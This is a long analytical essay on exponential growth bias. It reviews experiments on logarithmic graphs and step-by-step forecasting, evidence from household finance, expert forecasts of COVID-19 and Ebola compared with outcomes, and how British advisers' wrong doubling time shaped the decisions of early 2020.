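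In *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues tested reading a graph separately from forecasting with it. They showed 95 students in Vilnius fictional daily case counts for Spain, the Czech Republic and Finland, half of them on a linear axis and half on a logarithmic one.

| Task | Correct with linear axis | Correct with logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Read the number of new cases on one day | 86% | 42% |
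| Say in which of two periods cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say which country's path a third would follow | 60% | 96% |

The typical reading mistake was to treat the logarithmic axis as linear. A point halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 stands for about 316, the square root of 100 × 1,000, but many students read it as 500. Among the computer science students, 62% made this mistake, compared with 31% of the language students, although the difference was not statistically significant. When the students forecast a number, those shown linear axes guessed too low and those shown logarithmic axes guessed too high.

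The same misreading could explain both results. Someone can correctly extend a straight line on a logarithmic graph and still overestimate the final value by reading 500 where the axis shows 316. According to Melnik-Leroy and colleagues, Ciccione and colleagues also found overestimates with logarithmic axes, but only when the curve had no noise.

After two slides of explanation, the share of students with the linear axis who chose the right path for the third country rose from 61% to 93%. The computer science students' average forecast with this axis rose from 414 to 615, close to the correct 640, while the language students' average rose only from 282 to 406. However, everyone saw the slides and then answered the same questions again, with extra labels on the graphs, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time, as Melnik-Leroy and colleagues partly acknowledge.

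People in large American samples did worse with a logarithmic axis than with a linear one. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 people the actual count of US COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020. When asked in which of two weeks deaths had risen more, about 84% answered correctly with the linear axis and 41% with the logarithmic one. Participants also predicted the number of deaths a week later. About 41% of the linear group's predictions fell within the 95% range of a statistical forecast, compared with 30% of the logarithmic group's, which were generally higher.

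The course of the epidemic probably contributed to this. US deaths rose from 39,014 to 54,256 in that week, a doubling time of about 15 days, so the rapid growth of March was over. A graph that makes exponential growth easier to see is less useful when growth is slowing.

Ryan and Evers (2021), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, also found larger errors with logarithmic axes, both for real case counts (266 participants) and for an invented epidemic that grew exponentially (403 participants). But this finding depends on how they treated extreme answers. The tests they had registered in advance showed no significant difference, and they replaced those tests because the planned rule for outliers removed almost nothing. Predictions tended to be too low on both kinds of axis, with 77% too low for the real counts and 72% for the invented epidemic.

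The axis's effect on what people want governments to do is much less certain. The abstract of *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, an earlier version of Ryan and Evers's paper, reports that logarithmic graphs made COVID-19 seem less dangerous and lowered support for intervention. In Romano and colleagues' study, people shown the linear graph wanted businesses to stay closed longer but were less supportive of closing them in the first place.

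The mixed effects in Romano and colleagues' study may come from the analysis. The plain comparison between their two randomly chosen groups shows no significant difference in support for closures, the length of closures, use of masks or a tax to pay for masks. For example, the linear group wanted businesses closed 2.3 days longer than the other group's average of 65 days. The differences become significant only after adjustment for how well people understood the graph. But the axis had changed how well they understood it, and adjusting for a consequence of the treatment can create false differences. The plain comparison agrees with a Canadian study that Romano and colleagues cite, in which the axis had no effect.

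### Numbers instead of graphs

Plain numbers may work better than either kind of graph. For *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (2020), Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar recruited 334 people in 43 countries through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Participants saw three weekly COVID-19 counts from unnamed countries and forecast the next two weeks, with a small bonus for accuracy. A random half saw the counts as numbers and the rest saw them on a graph.

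Banerjee and colleagues measured the error on a logarithmic scale, as the share of the later growth that a forecast left out. The median error was 42% one week ahead and 46% two weeks ahead, or a b of about 0.58 and 0.54 if a is 1. In the later phase of the outbreaks, for instance, the average count reached 55,934 in the fifth week, while the median forecast was 18,000. People who saw numbers left out significantly less of the growth than people who saw graphs. In the 1975 experiment, b was also higher for numbers.

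The values of b are much higher than in 1975, but the two sets are only loosely comparable. Banerjee and colleagues judged forecasts against the counts that followed, and growth in real counts can speed up, slow down or reflect wider testing. Someone who compounded the three earlier counts perfectly could still have made a wrong forecast. The comparison between numbers and graphs does not have this weakness, because both groups' forecasts were judged against the same later counts.

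### Three attempts to correct the error

Better forecasts matter for policy only if they change what people are willing to do. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) tested whether they do, using three online studies of Americans in the second half of March 2020. Each study had more than 500 participants, according to an announcement on the website Therapy Toronto.

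In the first study, participants estimated the number of US cases on each of the previous five days, from 17 to 21 March. They put the early figures too high and the later ones too low, so on average they underestimated the growth over that period by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

This is weaker evidence of exponential growth bias than it seems, because the participants were recalling counts instead of projecting them. Someone who hadn't followed the daily figures and guessed a middling number for every day would also be too high early on and too low later, so the study can't distinguish a failure to compound from not knowing the counts.

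In the second study, Lammers and colleagues told a random half of the participants that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that US cases were doubling every three days. These participants described a steeper growth curve for the past week and expressed more support for social distancing (P = 0.019). But the instruction gave the growth rate as well as a warning about the bias, so it may have corrected mistaken beliefs about the rate.

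The third study has the cleanest design. All participants learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, and then estimated the number 15 days later. The control group answered in one step. The experimental group first wrote down estimates for days 3, 6, 9 and 12, which split the problem into five doublings. Their final estimates were 173% higher than the control group's, and they supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly (P = 0.024). Both groups had the same count and growth rate, so the difference must come from how they made the projection.

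Lammers and colleagues report only these P-values for the change in support, not its size. With about 500 people split into two equal groups, such P-values correspond to a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, or less with larger samples. That is a small effect, given that the forecast nearly tripled. A further analysis suggested that the higher forecasts produced the extra support, but they did not assign the forecasts at random. People who already favoured distancing may also have been more willing to write down large numbers.

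Sebastian Jäckle and Felix Ettensperger repeated the third study with 124 German students in November 2020 and reported the results in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (2021). The bias was about as strong as in the American sample, although the researchers had expected it to be weaker because the students had recently learned about exponential functions at school and had heard politicians talk about them for months. The students who worked in steps gave estimates that were 142% higher on average.

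Their support for limits on personal contacts was about 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale. Support for closing restaurants, compulsory masks and partly remote teaching did not change significantly. Jäckle and Ettensperger suggest that everyone understands why fewer contacts slow a virus, while the other measures are less obvious or were already popular. The difference for contacts could also be due to chance. Its P-value was 0.037 in the simplest test, and a result like that on at least one of four measures is not very surprising.

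They also found careless answers in the original American data. Of the 330 people who worked in steps, 37 put the first step at 500,000 or more, although doubling 50,000 gives 100,000. Such answers raise the average, so the figure of 173% is probably too high, though the German result suggests it is close to correct.

Step-by-step explanations are easy to give outside an experiment, but Jäckle and Ettensperger found only one when they searched a German newspaper for politicians' remarks about "exponential" growth. In September 2020, Chancellor Angela Merkel pointed out that daily infections had doubled three times in three months, from 300 to 2,400, and that three more doublings would bring them to 19,200 by Christmas.

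A drawback of the method is that it teaches people to keep doubling even when growth will slow. In late March 2020, an American who applied it to 50,000 cases would have predicted 1.6 million in 15 days. The death counts in Romano and colleagues' study show that growth had slowed sharply by mid-April, so a forecaster who damped the trend would have had some justification.

### From stated support to conduct

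None of these experiments measured what people did afterwards. Participants reported their views minutes after an exercise that made the danger look larger, and some may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. Supporting a rule is also different from following it, since a person may back a lockdown and still visit friends, or oppose it and stay at home out of fear.

Banerjee and colleagues asked participants how often they washed their hands, used sanitiser and wore masks. People with a larger bias reported doing these things somewhat less. The link was very weak, with bias alone accounting for less than 1% of the variation in reported compliance. A typical difference in bias between two people was associated with a difference of about 0.07 standard deviations in compliance. The compliance figures are self-reported, and Banerjee and colleagues say they cannot make definite causal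 claims.

Research on other health messages gives some reason to doubt that persuasion changes behaviour. *‘Cough and sneeze into your elbow’*, a field study from 2026, found no significant association between how often people had seen persuasive messages about respiratory viruses and whether they complied. Compliance depended far more on the kind of behaviour, and the odds that people stayed at home when ill were 83.5% lower than the odds that they coughed or sneezed into an elbow. The messages were not about exponential growth, but the result suggests that a correct forecast may do little to change behaviour when the recommended action is demanding.

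### Saving and borrowing

The main evidence about real decisions comes from household finance. Stango and Zinman measured the bias in American households by comparing the interest rate people expected on a loan with the rate implied by the repayments they expected. More biased households borrowed more and saved less, even after adjustment for many other characteristics. Levy and Tasoff paid a representative sample of Americans to answer questions and estimated that about a third ignored compounding completely. People with a stronger bias had built up fewer assets. Showing people a simple graph did not reduce the bias.

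These correlations fit the idea that people save too little because they underestimate how much their savings will grow, but they also fit other explanations. People who have saved for decades have had more chances to learn how interest compounds, so saving may reduce the bias. Patience, schooling or ease with numbers could also improve both a person's answers and their finances, and researchers can adjust only for the characteristics they have measured.

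In a field experiment that Schonger and Sele cite, the economist Changcheng Song explained compound interest to people in rural China, and their pension contributions rose by roughly 40%. So correcting the error can change what people do with their own money. But savers keep the whole return, while people who stay at home during an epidemic bear the burden themselves and share the benefit with everyone they might have infected, so they have a weaker reason to act even if they forecast the spread perfectly.

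## Expert forecasts of epidemics compared with what happened

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public. Infectious disease modelers work with compounding all the time, so they should do much better if the error comes from not understanding it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers asked such experts for numerical forecasts and later compared them with what happened.

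### Weekly forecasts of American cases

McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, ran 13 weekly surveys of infectious disease modellers between February and May 2020. A total of 41 modellers took part, about 19 in a typical week. At the start of each week, the experts forecast how many cases the United States would have confirmed by Sunday. In the first eight surveys, each expert gave a smallest, a most likely and a largest number. McAndrew and Reich turned each answer into a probability distribution and averaged the distributions, with equal weight for each expert.

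The median of this combined forecast was on average 51% too low in the first four surveys, but the average error in the other nine was 2.5%.

A forecast that is 51% too low is about one doubling behind. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19*, give 33,404 reported cases on 22 March and 139,061 a week later, a doubling every 3.4 days. If cases were growing about as fast in the preceding weeks, the experts were three or four days behind on a forecast made less than a week ahead. They would then have missed more than half of the growth, whereas online participants in the study by Banerjee and colleagues missed 42% when forecasting one week ahead.

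Expanding testing exaggerates growth, just as a falling reporting rate hides it. If infections double in a week and the share that tests detect also doubles, reported cases quadruple. If an expert projected infections perfectly but assumed a constant share, their forecast of reported cases would be 50% too low, almost exactly the average error in the early surveys.

The share of infections detected by tests probably rose a lot in those weeks, though nobody knows how fast. The experts' median estimates of this share were between 6% and 16%, while some models from 2021 suggest it was as low as 0.1%. For early March, most of these later models' estimates of total infections are 100 to 1,000 times higher than those from experts and models at the time. By the end of April, the estimates were much closer together. The early forecasts may therefore have been wrong because the experts assumed the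 wrong growth rate for reported cases, rather than because they failed to compound it.

The later improvement is also hard to interpret. From 9 March, McAndrew and Reich sent the experts feedback on their previous forecasts, which may have helped. But growth also slowed in April, and slow growth is easier to forecast. The figure of 2.5% makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because some that were too high cancelled out others that were too low. In the fifth survey, the combined forecast gave an 80% chance that the count on 22 March would lie between 7,061 and 24,180. The actual count was 33,404, so the median forecast was more than a quarter too low, and the other eight forecasts must have been too high on average.

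### The central guess and the range

All thirteen of the combined 90% ranges contained the eventual count, even when the median was far too low. This can happen because a small uncertainty about the growth rate becomes a large uncertainty about the outcome. Suppose there are 1,000 cases and they probably double every three days, but the doubling time could be anywhere from two to four days. The central forecast for two weeks later is about 25,000 cases, with a range from 11,000 to 128,000. Someone who plans hospital beds for 25,000 cases ignores the possibility of about five times as many.

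A range can also contain the outcome because it is too wide to be useful. McAndrew and Reich suspect that their 90% ranges may have been too wide, since all thirteen contained the outcome and about one in ten should miss. But if the forecasts were independent, thirteen well-judged 90% ranges would all contain the outcome about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that the ranges were too wide. The narrower 80% ranges for 22 and 29 March both missed.

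The combined ranges were wide partly because the experts disagreed. On 16 and 17 March, 18 of them forecast the count for 29 March, and 15 gave a highest number that turned out to be too low. In each of the first five surveys, the typical expert scored worse than an imaginary "unskilled forecaster" who spread the probability evenly between the lowest and highest numbers any expert had named. Averaging the forecasts compensated for some of the individual experts' overconfidence.

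The same experts also forecast how many Americans would die by the end of 2020. In five surveys between 16 March and 4 May, their central forecasts ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000, and the eventual count was 336,802. The forecasts were too low, but they are poor evidence of exponential growth bias. Fewer than 100 Americans had died when the experts first answered, so their first forecast already implied more than ten doublings. They also put the probability of more than 250,000 deaths at about 45%. A computational model that the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000 deaths.

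### British deaths in 2020

Recchia and colleagues ran a survey in Britain, almost entirely between 7 and 12 April 2020, that compared 140 experts with 2,086 laypeople. They recruited the experts through social media, and most were statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists. Everyone gave a best guess for the end of the year and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure.

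| Median forecast for the UK by the end of 2020 | Experts | Most numerate quarter of laypeople | All laypeople | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| Infections | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | about 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 |
| Share whose range contained the number of deaths | 36% | 16% | 10% | |

Experts forecast deaths only a little better than laypeople did, but they had a much more accurate picture of the epidemic. The laypeople expected far too few infections and thought each one much deadlier than it was, and these errors partly cancelled out in their forecasts of deaths. The most numerate laypeople expected 800,000 infections and 30 deaths per 1,000 infections, which would mean 24,000 deaths, close to their median forecast of 25,000. Laypeople may have forecast too few infections because they did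 not account for compounding, but many may not have known how many infections go undetected.

A forecast over more than eight months tests much more than an understanding of compounding. Britain has about 67 million people, so infections starting from a single case can double only 26 times before they reach the whole population. If they doubled every three or four days, that would take about three months. The number of deaths by December therefore depended mainly on when growth stopped and whether it restarted. Somebody who compounded perfectly but expected the spring lockdown to end the epidemic for good would have forecast far too few deaths, because a second wave came in the autumn.

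In a German survey that Recchia and colleagues cite, participants estimated in mid-March 2020 how many people in Germany would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. The death toll passed their median estimate 16 days later. Because the error appeared so soon, it has less to do with autumn policy, although the participants may still have misjudged the current count or the growth rate.

Recchia and colleagues warn that their experts answered without preparation and had little incentive to be accurate. The results may not apply to the British government's scientific advisers, who had models, data and time to discuss them.

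### The projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases

Experts have also overestimated epidemics. In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, in which Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues calculated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015 without a stronger response or changes in people's behaviour. They multiplied this by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases, which gave the well-known figure of 1.4 million. They derived the multiplier by comparing the number of hospital beds in use predicted by their model with experts' estimates of the actual number.

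The projection results almost entirely from compounding. Meltzer and colleagues expected about 8,000 reported cases by 30 September, including about 6,000 in Liberia. Cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. Continuing growth at the middle of each range for the 112 days to 20 January gives about 507,000 cases in Liberia and 18,000 in Sierra Leone, which together are close to the published total. Nearly all the projected cases therefore depended on cases in Liberia doubling another six times.

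The model did well at first. About two weeks after the last data it used, its estimates were 8.8% too high for Liberia (9 September) and 7.6% too low for Sierra Leone (13 September). The projection for January extended almost five months ahead, although Meltzer and colleagues suggested that a limit of about three months might be more appropriate.

The World Health Organization's *Ebola Situation Report* (2015) lists 8,622 cases in Liberia and 10,518 in Sierra Leone by 25 January 2015. The total of 19,140 is about one twenty-ninth of the projected 550,000. According to CDC's *2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* (2016), the final count was 24,802 for these two countries and 28,616 with Guinea. Comparing the final count with the higher projection of 1.4 million, as people often do, exaggerates the error, because only the projection includes unreported cases.

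In *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, Chretien, Riley and George (2015) reviewed 66 modelling papers and found that 18 of the 22 forecasts that assumed no new measures were too high. The average percentage error rose by 29% for each additional week of forecasting. Models that restrained growth, for instance by letting transmission decline over time, had errors about 90% smaller, so trend damping would have been right in this epidemic.

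Part of the reason is that Ebola did not spread exponentially within each district. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017), in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, report that district counts mostly followed slower curves, which a simple equation can describe:

dx/dt = rx^m

Growth is exponential when m = 1 and linear when m = 0. Values in between give curves that accelerate but take longer and longer to double. When m = ½, x grows as the square of time. People in experiments often seem to treat exponential growth as quadratic, which would have been correct for a district with m = ½.

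Ebola spreads through close contact, and more than 70% of infections may have happened within families or extended families. An infected person soon runs out of relatives to infect, and other people become more careful. National totals hid this pattern because they combined local outbreaks that started at different times. District data became public only in November 2014, after the main surge.

### Judging a warning that people acted on

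A projection of what will happen if nobody acts is not wrong just because people act and the outcome is better. The broadcaster KSL reported that senior CDC officials had asked Meltzer how bad the epidemic could get if nothing was done and how much difference more aid could make. The published answer covered both questions. In one scenario, Liberia gradually brought 70% of patients into treatment units or other settings with a low risk of transmission by late December, and the epidemic was almost over by 20 January.

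The projection may also have helped prompt the response. Keiji Fukuda of the World Health Organization said that it "galvanized countries – and people", according to Risk and Resilience Hub. Chowell and colleagues think the dire early estimates were probably the catalyst for the strong international response. David Ozonoff, a professor of environmental health, objected that an estimate is unscientific to the extent that it is meant to motivate people.

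However, the response can't explain the whole gap between projection and outcome, because the epidemic began to decline too early. Liberia's confirmed cases peaked in August and September at more than 300 a week (World Health Organization figures, reported in Lincoln Daily News, 2015), and the epidemic as a whole peaked around the beginning of October. Aid that governments promised in September could hardly have caused a decline that began in the same month. According to *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak in Guinea*, weekly forecasts for Liberia had already been too high for six weeks by 28 September, even in a scenario with reduced transmission.

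Local efforts and changes in behaviour may have reversed the epidemic's growth in Liberia before most of the foreign help arrived. The projection also assumed that these would stay the same, so it still wasn't strictly wrong. But the local growth curves give a reason to doubt that cases would have kept doubling without a response. In the Guinean district of Gueckedou, where the epidemic probably began, growth was already slower than exponential by April 2014, before any large-scale intervention.

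CDC's scenarios with intervention were also too pessimistic. The model predicted that new cases would peak at 1,335 a day if the expansion of treatment units began on 23 September. Two weeks at that rate would have produced about as many cases as Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported in total by late January. So the error came partly from the model and not only from the assumption that nobody would act.

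The scenarios were more useful for comparing start dates. Delaying the expansion by 30 days roughly tripled the peak to 4,178 cases a day, as expected if cases double every 20 days. The conclusion that delay was harmful did not depend on whether the epidemic would reach half a million cases.

McAndrew and Reich tried a fairer way of judging forecasts that depend on policy. On 4 May 2020 they asked their experts how many daily cases Texas would report in mid-June if it loosened its restrictions further, and how many if it did not. The central forecasts were 1,358 with further loosening and 825 without it. Texas then reopened its shops. The forecast for loosening was 23% off, and the forecast for no loosening was 54% off. The method works only if people can agree afterwards which policy the government followed.

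### Why early data cannot fix the turning point

An epidemic peaks when the net growth rate falls to zero, so forecasting the peak means knowing when two rates will become equal. Castro and colleagues give a formula for the case in which confinement is what stops the growth. Let β be the daily rate at which infected people infect others before confinement, and γ the daily rate at which they recover or die. Susceptible people enter confinement at a daily rate q and leave it at a daily rate p. Infections then peak after

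t = (1/(p + q)) × ln[βq / (γ(p + q) − βp)]

When the difference in the denominator is close to zero, a tiny change in p moves the peak by weeks, and when it is negative, confinement alone never produces a peak.

With typical values from Castro and colleagues' fit to the Spanish data (β = 0.425, γ = 0.021 and q = 0.062), infections peak on day 62 of confinement if 0.2% of confined people leave each day. If 0.3% leave, infections peak on day 87, and if 0.33% leave, they keep growing until too few people are left to infect. Yet on day 20 the number of infections at 0.33% is only 2.5% higher than at 0.2%. The rate at which people leave confinement, like the ceiling in logistic growth, matters most later and has almost no effect on the early counts.

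*Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* shows that, because of chance, even a forecaster who knows the true infection and recovery rates often can't predict an outbreak's final size. In its simplest model, infected people recover faster than they infect others, so every outbreak eventually dies out. But unless they recover at least about 2.4 times as fast, the standard deviation of the final size is larger than its average. The final size depends heavily on how many people the first few patients happen to infect, because every later case descends from them.

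Forecasters often recognise a turning point only after it has passed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, which analyses the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, finds that its method could detect turning points 5 to 10 days after they happened. For Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports that estimates of the epidemic's final size stabilised only once the data extended slightly beyond the turning point.

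The end of an epidemic can still be hard to predict after the peak. Castro and colleagues refitted their model to Spanish data up to 9 May 2020, three weeks after the peak. Their forecasts of when active cases would fall below 1,000 still spanned about three months.

### Experts and models in Congo

In *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025) compared experts' forecasts with those of two mathematical models during a later Ebola epidemic, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Between November 2019 and March 2020 they interviewed 15 experts, most of whom worked for the World Health Organization or the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. For each health zone, an expert distributed 20 chips, each representing a probability of 5%, over possible numbers of cases in the following month. The models made forecasts for the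 same zones.

The experts' combined forecasts were about as accurate as the models' forecasts. But 12 of the 15 experts overestimated the probability that zones would have at least 2 cases and underestimated the probability that they would have at least 20. In January, the experts gave Beni no chance of passing 20 cases, and it had 22. They also thought Mandima would probably have at least 2 cases in December, and it had none.

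Munday and colleagues suggest that the experts expected too many small clusters because they were cautious about the virus reaching new places but confident that responders would contain it quickly, as had often happened earlier in the epidemic. This is a form of trend damping. A general failure to account for compounding would not explain the error.

The evidence about large clusters is limited because only two of the surveyed zones reached 20 cases in any month from December to March. The epidemic was also dying out, which favoured forecasters who expected growth to fade. Some experts gave their forecasts up to two weeks before the month began, while the models used data up to the start of the month.

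## How governments read the first COVID-19 case counts

Unlike experts answering a survey, a government has to decide how to act on its estimates. Britain's decisions in early 2020 are unusually well documented. According to BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*, a public inquiry has released more than 7,000 documents from the time, including private messages and diaries. Some include the counts and growth rates officials were using, so we can often distinguish a failure to account for compounding from a bad count, a wrong growth rate or a reluctance to act.

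### The wrong doubling time

The British government took most of its scientific advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which relied on a group of epidemic modellers called SPI-M. *Epidemic interventions* (Gog and Hollingsworth, 2021) describes the modelling that SAGE considered in February 2020. The modelling assumed that each infected person would infect 2.2 others, a figure that came from a doubling time of five days.

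On 16 March, Prime Minister Boris Johnson warned that cases could double every five or six days without drastic action (INGSA, *Prime Minister issues social distancing advisory, tells Britons to avoid non-essential contact*, 2020). Two days later, SAGE still thought a doubling time of around five days or more was reasonable, according to minutes released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

The real doubling time was probably three to four days. In *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, Lorenzo Pellis and colleagues estimated that confirmed cases in European countries doubled every three days on average before strong measures took effect, with a range of 2.2 to 4.3 days. In *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) found that confirmed cases in England at first grew by about 21% a day, doubling every 3.6 days.

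| Doubling time | Growth in 9 days | Growth in 2 weeks | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 2.8-fold | 5-fold | 20 days |
| 5 days | 3.5-fold | 7-fold | 17 days |
| 4 days | 4.8-fold | 11-fold | 13 days |
| 3 days | 8-fold | 25-fold | 10 days |

SAGE's doubling time implied that cases would rise about sixfold in two weeks. They would rise 25-fold at the European average and 14-fold at the rate Arnold and colleagues found.

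The advisers' figure came mainly from early studies of the outbreak in Wuhan. According to Pellis and colleagues, estimates of five to seven days dominated the literature because they came from the best-known modelling groups and appeared in the most prestigious journals. Shorter estimates existed, some also based on Chinese data, but several had appeared only as preprints.

The attention given to the basic reproduction number, R₀, may have made the mistake harder to notice. R₀ is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune, and it contains no information about time. If everyone infects R₀ others exactly G days after catching the virus, the doubling time is

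T = G × ln 2 / ln R₀

If R₀ is 2.2, cases double every five days when the average time between one infection and the next is 5.7 days, but every three days when that time is 3.4 days. Advisers could therefore agree on R₀ and still be wrong about how much time they had. One influential early study estimated an R₀ of 2.2 from a doubling time of 7.4 days, using intervals between infections from the 2003 SARS epidemic.

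There were already signs in the published counts that cases were doubling faster than every five days. England had passed 100 confirmed cases by 3 March, and the whole UK had 1,950 two weeks later. These figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest nearly 20-fold growth, whereas doubling every five days would have given sevenfold growth. An adviser could reasonably have suspected that wider testing explained the difference. Pellis and colleagues answered this objection by showing that cases grew about as fast in several countries with different testing policies, and that the number of Italian patients in hospital and intensive care grew at a similar rate.

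The wrong doubling time also distorts estimates of how far one country is behind another. SAGE believed Britain was two to four weeks behind Italy. If one country has 16 times as many cases as another, the second is four doublings behind. That is 20 to 24 days at SAGE's doubling time of five to six days, but only 12 days if cases double every three days. Pellis and colleagues put Britain's lag at two weeks, the bottom of SAGE's range.

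The advisers corrected their estimate of the doubling time within days. Neil Ferguson, a modeller on SAGE, put it at 4.3 days on 17 March, according to Peston's *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak?* (2020). On 20 March, Pellis and colleagues and a team from Public Health England separately told SPI-M that it was about three days. SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), issued the same day, gives three to five days for patients in intensive care. By 23 March SAGE had narrowed this to three to four days, according to *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020).

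Pellis and colleagues think their own results contributed to the closure of pubs and restaurants on 20 March and to the lockdown Johnson announced on 23 March. But they add that a lockdown was already becoming unavoidable.

### Nine days of growth after a decision

A government that imposes a restriction has to wait to see whether it works. Symptoms of COVID-19 appear about five days after infection on average, and in Britain people who became seriously ill took about another five days to reach hospital. From 13 March, Britain told people with symptoms to stay at home and tested them only if they later needed hospital treatment. Most of a restriction's effect on infections would therefore have appeared in the case count only after about ten days.

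Pellis and colleagues estimated that it takes at least nine days for a control measure to visibly slow the growth in cases. After the self-isolation advice of 13 March, British cases kept growing at about 24% a day, compounded continuously, and rose roughly eightfold before growth began to slow. They found a similar delay in Italy after the government closed schools on 5 March. Two countries are a small sample. Both were also introducing further restrictions during the nine days, so it isn't certain which measure slowed the growth.

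Patients reach intensive care later still. SPI-M-O estimated on 20 March that any new measure would take two to three weeks to affect intensive care admissions. At its doubling times, the number of patients could grow at least sevenfold in that time if nothing else slowed the epidemic. SPI-M-O concluded that London would very likely run out of intensive care beds by the end of the month, even if the government acted that day. Extra beds could not solve the problem, because doubling hospital capacity would delay the shortage by only one doubling time.

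The government's original plan failed because cases grew fast and the effect of restrictions took a long time to show. Until mid-March, advisers hoped to tighten restrictions gradually and produce a wave of infections that hospitals could manage. BBC News reported that Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, later told the Inquiry that the scientists had been wrong to think they could control the epidemic that precisely. If cases double every six days, they nearly triple before the effect of a restriction shows, and a government may have time to correct a mistake, but it has much less room to do so if cases rise eightfold over the same delay.

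### Which error delayed Britain?

Britain's case count was unreliable. In mid-March the country could carry out only about 5,000 or 6,000 tests a day, and an expert explained in a comment for the Science Media Centre that it had recently concentrated them on patients in critical care. Narrowing the tests in this way can hide how fast cases are growing as well as how many there are.

The data were also late. On 13 March, SAGE concluded from a lag of five to seven days in the modellers' data that Britain had more cases than SAGE had thought and might be further along the epidemic curve (*SAGE 15 minutes* (2020)). The wrong growth rate made this lag look less serious than it was. A lag of that length understates cases by a factor of about two if they double every five or six days, but by a factor of three to five if they double every three days.

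Using the wrong doubling time is a different error from exponential growth bias, though both can produce the same forecasts. A person who knows that cases double every three days but accounts for only 50% to 60% of the compounding, like the typical participant in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, gives the same answer as an unbiased person who believes that they double every five or six. The British forecasts alone therefore aren't enough to tell which error the advisers made, but the advisers stated their doubling time, and their models compounded it correctly.

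Evidence that ministers failed to account for exponential growth is much harder to find. *Domesticating models* (Engelmann, Montgomery and colleagues, 2022) notes that by late February the modellers' reasonable worst case was that 80% of the population would catch the virus and about 520,000 would die. Newspapers repeatedly reported such figures without much alarm. On 14 March, staff in Johnson's office drew curves on a whiteboard and wrote that more than 100,000 people could die in hospital corridors. The modellers and Johnson's staff did not think that a small case count meant a small epidemic.

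Knowing the worst case is not the same as understanding how soon it could arrive, however. Gog and Hollingsworth show that in the simplest epidemic model, the share of people who are eventually infected depends only on R₀. If z is that share, then

z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

which gives 84% for an R₀ of 2.2, whether the epidemic takes three months or three years. A minister could have remembered the 80% and still imagined a slow, steady climb towards it. That would be exponential growth bias, and it would fit a government that knew the danger but saw no hurry.

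The private messages released so far don't settle whether ministers underestimated how fast cases would grow. On 7 March, Health Secretary Matt Hancock wrote to Johnson about preparing requests to the public "when the moment is right", and Johnson replied that they should talk on Monday because he was off to the rugby. The exchange suggests a lack of urgency, but neither man mentioned a growth rate or a date. No minister in the documents discussed here forecast fewer cases than their own count and doubling time implied.

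Johnson gave the Inquiry a different explanation. He had seen the forecasts, but "I don't think we attached enough credence to those forecasts", partly because of experience with earlier diseases that had spread from animals (The BMJ). This resembles trend damping, learned from outbreaks that had faded, more than a failure to account for compound growth. He gave this explanation years later while defending his record, so it is not strong evidence, but disbelief in the forecasts would explain why the worst case caused so little alarm.

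The government also delayed restrictions on purpose. The modellers assumed that very strong restrictions would only postpone infections until a second wave, so they tried to time weaker ones to flatten a single wave. On 12 March, the government argued that measures introduced too early would not protect people when the risk was greatest and could have a huge social impact. Engelmann and colleagues write that models helped to justify delay during this period. They also cite a study by Evans, who argues that ministers and SAGE demanded more certainty from the evidence than a precautionary decision required.

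The advisers believed cases were doubling every five or six days. At that rate, a week's delay makes the epidemic 2.2 to 2.6 times as large when measures begin. At the actual, faster rate, it becomes about four or five times as large. The mistake made waiting look less harmful than it was, but even at the slower rate, officials who wanted the fewest possible infections should have hurried. They waited because they were trying to manage the wave and to limit the social and economic damage.

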